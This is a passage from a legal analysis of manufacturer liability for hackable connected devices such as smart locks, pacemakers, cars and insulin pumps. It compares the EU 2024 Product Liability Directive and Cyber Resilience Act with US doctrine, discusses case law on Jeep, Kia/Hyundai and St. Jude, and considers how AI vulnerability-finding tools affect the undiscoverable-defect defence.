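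Recital 51 adds that the Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". A manufacturer may therefore stop supporting a product without breaching the Directive, but it may have to pay for any resulting injuries as long as it can still supply updates.

Under the new Directive, a manufacturer that can still update a device would remain exposed to liability until the ten-year limit on claims. This could matter a great deal for old devices. Of the 181 vulnerabilities in network equipment first exploited in 2025, 42.5 per cent affected products that VulnCheck classed as at or probably at the end of their life. It put a product in the "probably" group if the manufacturer had issued no update for at least two years. Some of those manufacturers may still have been able to issue one. The rule also gives a manufacturer a reason to shut down its update system when official support ends,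 which would leave owners worse off.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Directive leaves detailed security requirements to other laws, and for most connected devices the main one will be the Cyber Resilience Act. Recital 1 of the Act lists widespread vulnerabilities and "insufficient and inconsistent" security updates as problems. Smart door locks and baby monitors are among the products that must pass a stricter assessment before sale. The Act does not cover insulin pumps and other medical devices, which have their own EU regulation.

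Only one of the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties for manufacturers applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (2025) says that they must also report severe security incidents, and that they must send a first warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and national response teams within 24 hours. A fuller notice is due after 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. The duty covers devices already on the market. Discovery of a vulnerability does not trigger it without reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the vulnerability.

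The other duties start on 11 December 2027:

- Manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product and, on the basis of that assessment, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. *Position* points out that they will have to check the code they take from others as well as their own.
- They must test products regularly, deal with vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

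These dates leave a gap of about a year. A lock sold in March 2027 will fall under the new Directive in any member state that has implemented it, but the Act's rules on design and updates will not apply unless the manufacturer substantially modifies the lock after December 2027. If they do not apply, the owner cannot use a breach of them to prove a defect and will have to argue from what people are entitled to expect. The Act may still help, since a judge could treat duties that legislators adopted in 2024 as good evidence of what the public was entitled to expect by 2027.

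The strongest criticism of the Act concerns the word "known". *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) objects that a manufacturer assesses a product once, when it goes on sale, and again only if it substantially modifies the product. A camera can pass with no known vulnerabilities, and a week later an AI tool may find one that was there all along. The camera still complies because it has not changed. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots, and his remedy is the continuous automated defence that such companies supply. The criticism is still sound, and it shows why liability matters, since a camera can satisfy the Act and yet be defective under the Directive.

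He also doubts that updates can arrive in time. In the data he cites, the median time between the publication of a vulnerability and a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. VulnCheck, which counts only vulnerabilities that attackers have used, put the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation at 80 days in early 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The two medians measure different things, but both have fallen. Attackers may strike before even a prompt manufacturer has an update ready, and promptness is not a defence under the Directive.

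### What consumers contemplate about hacking

In an American state that follows section 402A, the owner of the same lock would have to show that it was more dangerous than the ordinary consumer would expect. Whether the owner could show this depends on how generally one describes the danger, as with the argument that hackability is an inherent danger. Many people have probably read that cheap connected devices are insecure, but far fewer know that a particular lock opens for anyone who imitates its owner's phone.

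Wide publicity about a vulnerability can weaken a claim under this standard. If everyone knows that a lock is easy to hack, its manufacturer can argue that buyers contemplate the danger. This argument would best protect the manufacturer's most notorious products and would be unavailable to a manufacturer whose mistakes were rare and obscure.

Default passwords are the most realistic case. Security advisers have told people for years to change a new device's password, so a manufacturer could plausibly argue that the ordinary consumer knows the risk of not changing it. It could not make that argument about a password that the owner cannot change or even see. A claimant in California could avoid the argument by using the second test in *Barker*, under which the manufacturer would have to justify shipping every lock with the same password when giving each its own would cost very little.

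In Europe, publicity should weaken the claim much less, because the test is what people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can foresee that many owners will never change a default password, so a court would probably treat this as ordinary carelessness that a safe design must allow for. The legislators also found, in recital 1 of the Cyber Resilience Act, that users have too little information to choose secure products, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that buyers had understood and accepted the risk.

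### Proposals to list defects in advance

*Standards for Software Liability* (2024), by the American lawyer Jim Dempsey, proposes a legal minimum that does not depend on what consumers expect. It would list specific features and coding mistakes that software must not contain, and a product with any of them would fall below the standard without further argument. For other flaws, courts would use an analysis like the one for design defects, and developers who followed good practices would be protected from liability (a "safe harbour").

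Some people who work on the classification find the idea appealing. After MITRE published its 2025 ranking, a contributor to the mailing list of the classification's board complained that the same classes kept appearing after 16 years of publicity, and asked at what point their presence in software amounts to negligence (*Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs*). Negligence depends on fault, but a legislator could as easily make the same classes defects under strict liability.

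A list would spare claimants an expensive argument about cost and expectations, and manufacturers would know in advance what to avoid. But the classes describe types of mistake, and the same type can be deadly in one product and harmless in another. The NCSC recognises a group of vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit, for example because the program never runs the faulty code. A rule that made every member of a class a defect would include these, although most claims based on them would fail because the claimant could not prove causation. Contributors also disagree about which class a vulnerability belongs to, and they would disagree more if liability depended on it. A short list of product features, such as a permanent shared password or an unlocking command that requires no authentication, would avoid most of these problems.

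No such list is federal law, and the *AI LEAD Act* would leave judges to decide what counts as a defect. The European Law Institute mentions a second draft bill, circulated in March 2026, and a project on civil liability for artificial intelligence that the American Law Institute began in 2024. Advisers to that project discussed its second preliminary draft in June 2026. Europe has come closer to a list, because after December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will supply many of the safety requirements that courts use to judge a product.

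### The manufacturers' case and the undiscoverable defect

Manufacturers can fairly reply that no software is free of flaws. In studies the NCSC collected, the average was 0.5 defects per thousand lines of code in 1986 and one per thousand in 2019. At the 2019 rate, a lock with 200,000 lines of code would contain about 200 defects, though attackers could use only some of them. One study also found that the amount of code in a typical system doubles every three and a half years. The Cyber Resilience Act allows for this by requiring manufacturers to look for vulnerabilities and fix them, but not to sell perfect software.

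People are not entitled to expect flawless code, but it doesn't follow that they must accept any particular flaw. Lock manufacturers can still spread the cost of injuries across all their customers, although a simultaneous attack on every lock would be much harder to insure against than springs that break a few at a time.

Manufacturers have a defence under Article 11(1)(e) if they can prove that a defect was undiscoverable. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces the dispute over this defence to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in about 4,000 German babies. The European Commission's 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament wanted to exempt them, and the 1985 Directive compromised by including the defence but letting member states leave it out. Izquierdo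 Grau wants to abolish it for products that contain artificial intelligence, or at least read it very narrowly, arguing that it would leave too many injured people without compensation.

The test is objective. According to recital 52, courts must look to the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A small company that had never heard of a method of attack cannot rely on its ignorance if specialists had published the method.

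The recurrence of a class of vulnerability matters most to this defence. Suppose a lock's software fails to check the length of an incoming message, and nobody notices until an attacker finds the mistake. Programmers have known about that class of mistake for decades and have methods of finding it. By the reasoning that Mr Justice Burton applied to infected blood, a manufacturer that knows software often contains unchecked input can hardly call one more instance undiscoverable. The defence would apply only to new kinds of attack, such as one that exploited a physical property of computer chips that nobody had thought to study.

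Timing could narrow the defence further. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer would prefer the earlier date, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If a lock stays under its manufacturer's control until 2032, the manufacturer may have to show that the defect could not have been discovered at any point in that period. A literal reading would defeat the defence for an injury in 2028 if the knowledge needed to discover the defect emerged only in 2029. But a court might well consider only what was discoverable before the injury.

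### When AI tools can find the flaw

In 2026 AI tools find vulnerabilities cheaply and in large numbers. Mayoral-Vilches describes a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose final took place in August 2025. The competing systems searched 54 million lines of code, identified 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted, and found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. The average cost was about $152 per task. In March 2026 an AI agent found 38 vulnerabilities in a robotic lawn mower made by Hookii. By combining them, the agent could override the mower's safety functions and the boundary that keeps the mower in the garden. The problem affected at least 267 machines.

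Attackers have so far used few of the vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such vulnerabilities that had been published and found evidence that 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, had been exploited, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026 the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent over the previous six months, while the number newly exploited grew by 10 per cent. These figures stop in June, and attackers often take months or years to use a published vulnerability.

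The undiscoverable-defect defence, however, depends on whether anyone could have found the flaw, not on whether attackers have used it. If a tool on general sale would have found the mistake in a lock's software for a few hundred dollars, the manufacturer can hardly prove that the mistake was undiscoverable. Izquierdo Grau had already argued that AI and machine translation make scientific knowledge so accessible that manufacturers will struggle to plead ignorance. Tools that examine the product itself weaken the defence further, because they can reveal defects that no publication describes.

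Making weaknesses cheaper to find also changes the weighing of risks against benefits. In the earlier example with the lower probability of attack, a €4 chip prevented only €2 of expected harm, so the lock without it was not defective. If an AI tool found a way to correct the weakness in software for €1 per lock, the correction would be justified because it would cost less than the expected harm. Attackers have the same tools, so the probability of harm may also rise.

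Manufacturers can reasonably object that having a list of possible flaws does not amount to knowing about actual ones. Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model had made 23,019 findings in other people's software. By VulnCheck's count, only 126 had led to published vulnerabilities, and attackers had used one. Someone has to check each finding, and a small manufacturer may receive more than it can examine. The objection has some force under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a manufacturer could say that it did not yet "know" of an exploitable vulnerability among thousands of unchecked reports. It has much less force under the Directive, where the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, so avoiding such tools in order to remain ignorant would not help a manufacturer in court.

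The hardest question is which tools count when deciding whether a flaw was discoverable. Recital 52 refers to accessible knowledge, but an AI company may give its most capable model only to selected partners, or to nobody outside the company. A lock manufacturer could argue that a flaw only such a model could find was undiscoverable at the time. That argument would fail for injuries that occurred after the company or a competitor started selling an equally capable model, provided the manufacturer could still update the lock.

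## Injuries caused by attackers: causation, damage and proof

In both America and Europe, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable only if the claimant also proves damage of a kind that the law covers and a causal link between the defect and that damage. Both are harder to prove when an attacker is involved. Many attacks cause losses that product liability law does not cover, and when an attack does injure someone, the manufacturer can blame the attacker.

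### Hackable cars that nobody hacked

In 2015 security researchers hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* journalist was driving it, in a test he had agreed to. They used a vulnerability in uConnect, the car's infotainment system. The manufacturer, FCA (formerly Chrysler), recalled the affected vehicles and supplied a free software update, and federal regulators concluded that the update removed the vulnerability. According to Justia's summary of the appeal decision, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), nobody successfully hacked any other vehicle.

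Four customers sued FCA and Harman, which had designed the system. They had suffered no physical harm, but argued that they would have paid less for their cars if they had known about the vulnerability. In July 2018, a judge let three statewide classes of customers go forward, according to the Southern District of Illinois' *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (2020). Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It* puts their size at 220,000 Jeep drivers.

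The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2022. Federal courts hear claims only from people with a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. After the defendants challenged the customers to prove that they had overpaid, the customers could no longer rely on allegations, and they offered no evidence.

A similar claim against Toyota and other defendants had failed at an earlier stage. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, noted that the owners knew of no car hacked outside a controlled setting and called the risk speculative. It also found no facts behind their claim to have overpaid, such as falling resale values or a danger so immediate that they had to stop driving. Nearly all cars on the market, it added, had wireless technology that might be open to hacking. That remark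 suggests a difficulty in proving overpayment, because if every model has similar weaknesses, no model will sell at a discount for having them.

Neither court decided whether the cars were defective. *Flynn* does not rule out overpayment as an injury, since those customers lost for lack of evidence. European buyers' claims for overpayment would also fail under the 2024 Directive, which does not cover purely financial loss.

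### The St. Jude pacemakers

In August 2017 the FDA announced a firmware update for about 465,000 St. Jude Medical pacemakers in the United States. Abbott had by then bought the company. Without the update, a nearby attacker could change a pacemaker's commands, draining the battery or pacing the heart wrongly. The FDA knew of no patient harmed in this way.

The update took about three minutes at a clinic and carried small risks of its own. Based on the company's experience with an earlier update, the FDA put the rate of incomplete updates that restored the old firmware at 0.161 per cent, lost settings at 0.023 per cent and complete loss of function at 0.003 per cent. At that last rate, about 14 pacemakers would have stopped working if all 465,000 patients had accepted the update.

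A patient with a vulnerable but working pacemaker is in much the same legal position as the Jeep owners. In Europe, *Boston Scientific* would not entitle such a patient to the cost of a replacement, because an update was enough to fix the defect. A patient whose pacemaker failed during the update would have an injury and no attacker to share the blame. The 2024 Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective updates as well as missing ones, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by issuing an update quickly.

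### Kia and Hyundai

Thieves exploited a weakness in Kia and Hyundai cars on a large scale. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025) sets out the allegations of 17 cities and towns in seven states, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. Between 2011 and 2022 the companies produced 25 models without engine immobilisers, which lock the engine when someone tries to start it without the right key. Immobilisers had been standard in the industry since the 1990s, and the companies fitted them to some of their more expensive models. These facts would be very strong evidence for a claimant who needed to prove a reasonable alternative design.

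In late 2020, teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos that showed how to start these cars with a USB connector, often in under a minute. Thefts soared in the first half of 2021. Thieves sped through school zones and crowds, and hit pedestrians. By February 2023, the US road safety agency NHTSA had linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

The cities sued the companies for negligence and public nuisance to recover the cost of the police work and damage. They accepted that they could not bring product liability claims because they were not the cars' users or consumers. The companies replied that nobody has a general duty to stop criminals from harming others. The cities said they were asking only for a reasonably designed car, which the companies could have built before any thefts occurred.

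New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v Beretta* (2001) that gun manufacturers owed no comparable duty, because thousands of victims might sue and the manufacturers' connection to the shootings was too remote. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit asked the New York court whether the carmakers owed the state's cities a duty of care, since the cities alleged that the cars were defective and the guns in *Hamilton* were not. One Ninth Circuit judge dissented, arguing that a federal theft-protection standard displaced the claims.

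On the same day, the Ninth Circuit let the Ohio and Wisconsin cities pursue their negligence claims (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities' Negligence Claims*, 2025). It refused to rehear the appeal that August (Curley, *Hyundai, Kia Can't Get Rehearing On Cities' Car Theft MDL*, 2025). The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in September (*City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc*, 2025). But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief against the cities, lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026. The New York court, which also decided *MacPherson*, will therefore apparently not rule in this case on whether a carmaker must protect strangers from thieves.

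Car owners reached a settlement much earlier. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that it covered more than 9 million vehicles and was worth $200 million, including up to $145 million for drivers. Quinn Emanuel, which represented the companies, values it at over $275 million and notes that they did not admit liability (*Unanimous Ninth Circuit Win in "Kia Boyz" Class Action*, 2026). Two objectors complained that the deal shortchanged owners whose cars had not been stolen, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in January 2026 (Clough, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, 2026). In a separate $9 million settlement with 35 states, half the money goes to owners (Daily Journal, *Kia, Hyundai agree to $9M multistate settlement over theft technology*, 2025).

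Insurers that paid for stolen cars are still suing. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived their claims against the Korean parent companies (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) suggests that $1 billion may be at stake. The ruling concerned only whether a California court has jurisdiction over the parents, which the lower court must now re-examine (Law360, *9th Circ. Says Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Can't Slip Theft MDL*). No appeals court has held that a car without an immobiliser is defective.

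### Whether a crime breaks the causal link

In American negligence law, a crime by a third party does not always excuse the manufacturer. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, the crime does not end liability if the chance of such a crime is what makes the conduct careless. A lock is meant to keep burglars out, for example, so a burglary can hardly count as an unforeseen intervening event.

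A manufacturer can also be strictly liable when someone else's wrongdoing contributed to the injury. In *Cronin*, another driver's sudden turn led to the collision, but the supplier of the van was still liable for the weak hasp. A manufacturer could argue that a deliberate attack is different from careless driving, and a jury might find a very unusual attack too remote. That argument is much weaker once somebody has warned the manufacturer about the vulnerability.

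Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 Directive provides more directly that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability where that act and a defect together cause the damage. The 1985 Directive had a similar rule, but recital 55 of the new one specifically mentions a third party exploiting a vulnerability. The manufacturer may try to recover the money from the attacker under national law, if the attacker can be found. Wagner's principle that liability should follow control helps to justify this rule, because the manufacturer can inspect and repair the software in a pump, while a patient cannot.

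Article 13 applies only if the defect was one of the causes of the damage. If a smart lock has a serious vulnerability but a burglar gets in with a code he saw the owner type, the owner has no claim based on the vulnerability. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe a Danish case decided on the same ground. Somali pirates captured a ship whose captain had carelessly failed to increase the watch or teach the crew to use the alarms. The crew lost their claim because the court found that the pirates would have captured the ship anyway.

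An attack may also cause injury through the victim's own decision. If an attacker falsifies a glucose reading and the patient then injects a fatal dose of insulin by hand, the software prompted the injection but did not deliver it. The European Law Institute warns that causation may be difficult to establish in such cases, and that national law still governs problems such as alternative causes. A court should not find causation very difficult to establish in this example, because the patient relied on the reading to choose her dose, as the product was meant to help her do.

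Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that an attack by a hostile state or a terrorist group could count as *force majeure* in Danish law, which would excuse the manufacturer. They compare such an attack to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The 2024 Directive makes this hard to accept as a separate defence, because *force majeure* is not among the exemptions in Article 11. The attacker's strength would matter at an earlier stage, when the court decides what safety people are entitled to expect. They are not entitled to expect a fitness tracker to withstand an intelligence agency, for example. But if a state's hackers exploited a mistake that any competent programmer would have avoided, the state's resources should not excuse the manufacturer.

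In a Danish negligence claim, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect a robot manufacturer to avoid liability if it proves that the hospital's poor network security caused the failure. Under Article 13, however, the hospital is another third party, so if the robot was also defective, the patient can claim the full amount from its manufacturer.

### Which losses count in Europe

Article 6 of the 2024 Directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data. The Directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage and no longer allows national caps on compensation, as Wagner notes. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law.

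The exceptions bar claims for the defective product itself and for property used only for work. Wagner sees no good reason to treat businesses worse than consumers here. The rule for data is stricter, because it excludes any data used even partly for work. If malware ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for both work and family video calls, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' pictures.

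Recital 20 adds that lost data causes no material loss if the owner can restore it free of charge, for instance from a backup. It also distinguishes destroying data from leaking it. Leaks and other invasions of privacy do not trigger liability under the Directive, although data protection law may provide compensation.

These rules exclude much of the harm people fear from a hacked home camera. If a stranger watches a family for months and publishes the recordings, the camera may well be defective, but the family cannot claim for distress or lost privacy alone. A family member who develops a medically recognised illness could claim. If burglars use the camera to learn when the house is empty, the family can claim for a smashed cabinet, provided it proves the causal link. A claim for a stolen necklace is more doubtful, because Article 6 refers to "damage to, or destruction of" property and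 does not mention theft. A court would have to interpret those words broadly to cover a necklace that is presumably intact.

A hijacked router may cause large losses but hardly any damage that the Directive covers. Attackers often gather such devices into a botnet, a network of machines they control together, and use it to flood a website with traffic. The router's owner notices at most a slow connection. If the botnet knocks an online shop offline, the shop loses sales, but the Directive does not cover this loss because it is purely economic. A company that owns the shop could not claim in any case, because the Directive protects only natural persons. The law therefore gives router manufacturers little reason to prevent the harm that insecure routers most often do to others.

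The American settlement over the Kia thefts compensates owners, but in a European court the owner of a stolen car could not claim for the car, since it is the defective product. A city could not claim for its police costs. A pedestrian struck by a fleeing thief could claim if the missing immobiliser made the car defective, and Article 13 would prevent the carmaker from reducing its liability by blaming the thief.

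### Proving what happened inside the device

An attacker may leave no trace, and the manufacturer usually holds whatever records exist. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja distinguish direct proof, based on what somebody saw or can read in log files, from indirect proof, which is inferred from the circumstances. If the logs are missing, they advise an injured patient to show that neither human error nor anything else outside the machine can explain the injury. The manufacturer must then disclose its files or leave the claim unanswered.

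This approach has a large advantage for the patient, who need not prove that there was an attack. If the manufacturer of a surgical robot argues that a motor controller failed and that nobody hacked the robot, it is describing an ordinary defect, for which it is also liable. Only a cause outside the product, such as a surgeon's mistake, would help its defense.

Two Danish cases show how much evidence such proof requires. In 1939 a farmer's cattle died in the week after he fed them black treacle. No vet could prove poisoning clinically, but the animals had been healthy, and those that had eaten no treacle survived. The Supreme Court found that nothing else could have killed them. In 2003 a rose grower lost a similar argument about peat. His roses had stopped growing crookedly when he changed to another peat, but an expert found the original peat fit for use, and the court did not accept that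 the improvement proved the original peat was the cause.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that a patient injured by a hack is closer to the cattle farmer, because inadequate defences are a defect that the manufacturer can be expected to prevent. That seems a little optimistic, because the farmer could compare animals that had eaten the treacle with animals that had not, while a patient usually has only one operation to examine. Danish judges can reverse the burden of proof when only the defendant has access to the evidence, but they rarely do.

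Under Article 9 of the 2024 Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the manufacturer must compile from what it already holds, so the manufacturer could not satisfy the request by handing over a million unreadable log entries. The manufacturer can also obtain evidence from the claimant, such as the phone that controlled a pump.

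Article 10 then allows the court to presume certain facts, and the manufacturer may rebut each presumption:

- The product is presumed defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The causal link is presumed if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
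- Either or both may be presumed if proof would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

The second ground for presuming a defect is particularly useful after an attack because, under Recital 46, a product breaches a safety requirement if it lacks the legally required means of recording its operation. Missing logs may therefore count against a manufacturer that failed to provide for them.

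The presumption of causation gives little help to the first victim of a new attack, because under recital 47 courts should decide whether damage is typical of a defect mainly from similar cases, and there are none to cite. A product can be defective even if such attacks are rare, but their rarity makes causation harder to prove. Such victims would have to rely on the rule for excessive difficulty, under which they need only show that causation is likely, rather than highly probable as many national courts demand.

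American claimants have no equivalent list, but they can demand documents before trial. Some can also ask the jury to infer a defect under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*. A manufacturer will reply that this inference fails if the attacker was the only cause.

### An insulin pump left unpatched for six months

In this invented example, a company starts selling an insulin pump in Europe and the United States in early 2027. On 1 March 2028, a researcher tells the company that the pump accepts radio commands that somebody has recorded and replayed. The company can update every pump remotely but does nothing for six months. On 1 September, a stranger in a café replays a command, and the pump delivers a large extra dose. The patient faints on the stairs, breaks her wrist and smashes her phone. The pump's log records the dose but not who ordered it, and the police never find the stranger.

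In Europe, the patient would argue that people are entitled to expect a pump to reject a stranger's commands. If she can identify a binding safety requirement that the pump breached, the court will presume that the pump was defective. The company cannot argue that the defect arose after sale, because the weakness was there from the start. It would also struggle to argue that the flaw was undiscoverable, because a researcher had described it six months before the injury.

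Causation will probably be the main dispute. The company will suggest that she ordered the dose herself and forgot. She can answer with the record on her phone, which shows no such order, and ask the court to make the company disclose the researcher's report and the company's own tests. If the evidence rules out her own mistake, it hardly matters whether an attacker or a fault in the pump produced the dose. Under Article 13, the company cannot use an attacker's involvement to reduce its liability.

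| Loss | 2024 Directive | Section 402A |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital treatment, €4,000 | Yes; an insurer that paid may take over the claim | Yes |
| Lost wages, €2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Broken phone, €600 | Yes, even if she also used it for work | Yes |
| Replacement pump, €3,500 | No | Usually only under a warranty |
| Contract her employer lost, €10,000 | No | No |
| Glucose readings the stranger copied | No; data protection law may help | No |

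She would recover €7,100 under the Directive, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she has good reason to blame herself until an expert examines the pump in 2030, the three years may begin only then.

In the United States, federal law might bar her claim before a court considered whether the pump was defective. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims about medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval. If her pump reached the market through a less strict process, she could argue under section 402A that ordinary patients do not expect a stranger to be able to send commands to their pumps. Where the *Restatement (Third)* applies, she would propose an alternative design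 that rejects replayed commands. In California, the company would have to justify leaving that check out.

The six-month delay would add little to her strict liability claim, since the pump was already defective when it left the seller, but it would greatly strengthen her negligence claim. The company knew about the danger and could have removed it but didn't, and a jury might also award punitive damages. The researcher's warning would also make it hard for the company to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

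The date the pump became unsafe would matter more than the length of the delay. If the pump had met every reasonable expectation in 2027 and become unsafe only when researchers invented a new attack in 2028, section 402A would help her much less, because it applies to a product's condition when it left the seller. She would need to prove that the company had been careless afterwards. The European rules would still cover the missing update, because the company could have supplied it.

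If the company had instead issued an update in May and she had not installed it, a European court could reduce or refuse her compensation, but only if she had been negligent. She probably would have been negligent if she had ignored four months of reminders for a one-minute update, but probably not if she had waited to see her doctor first because the update might disable the pump.
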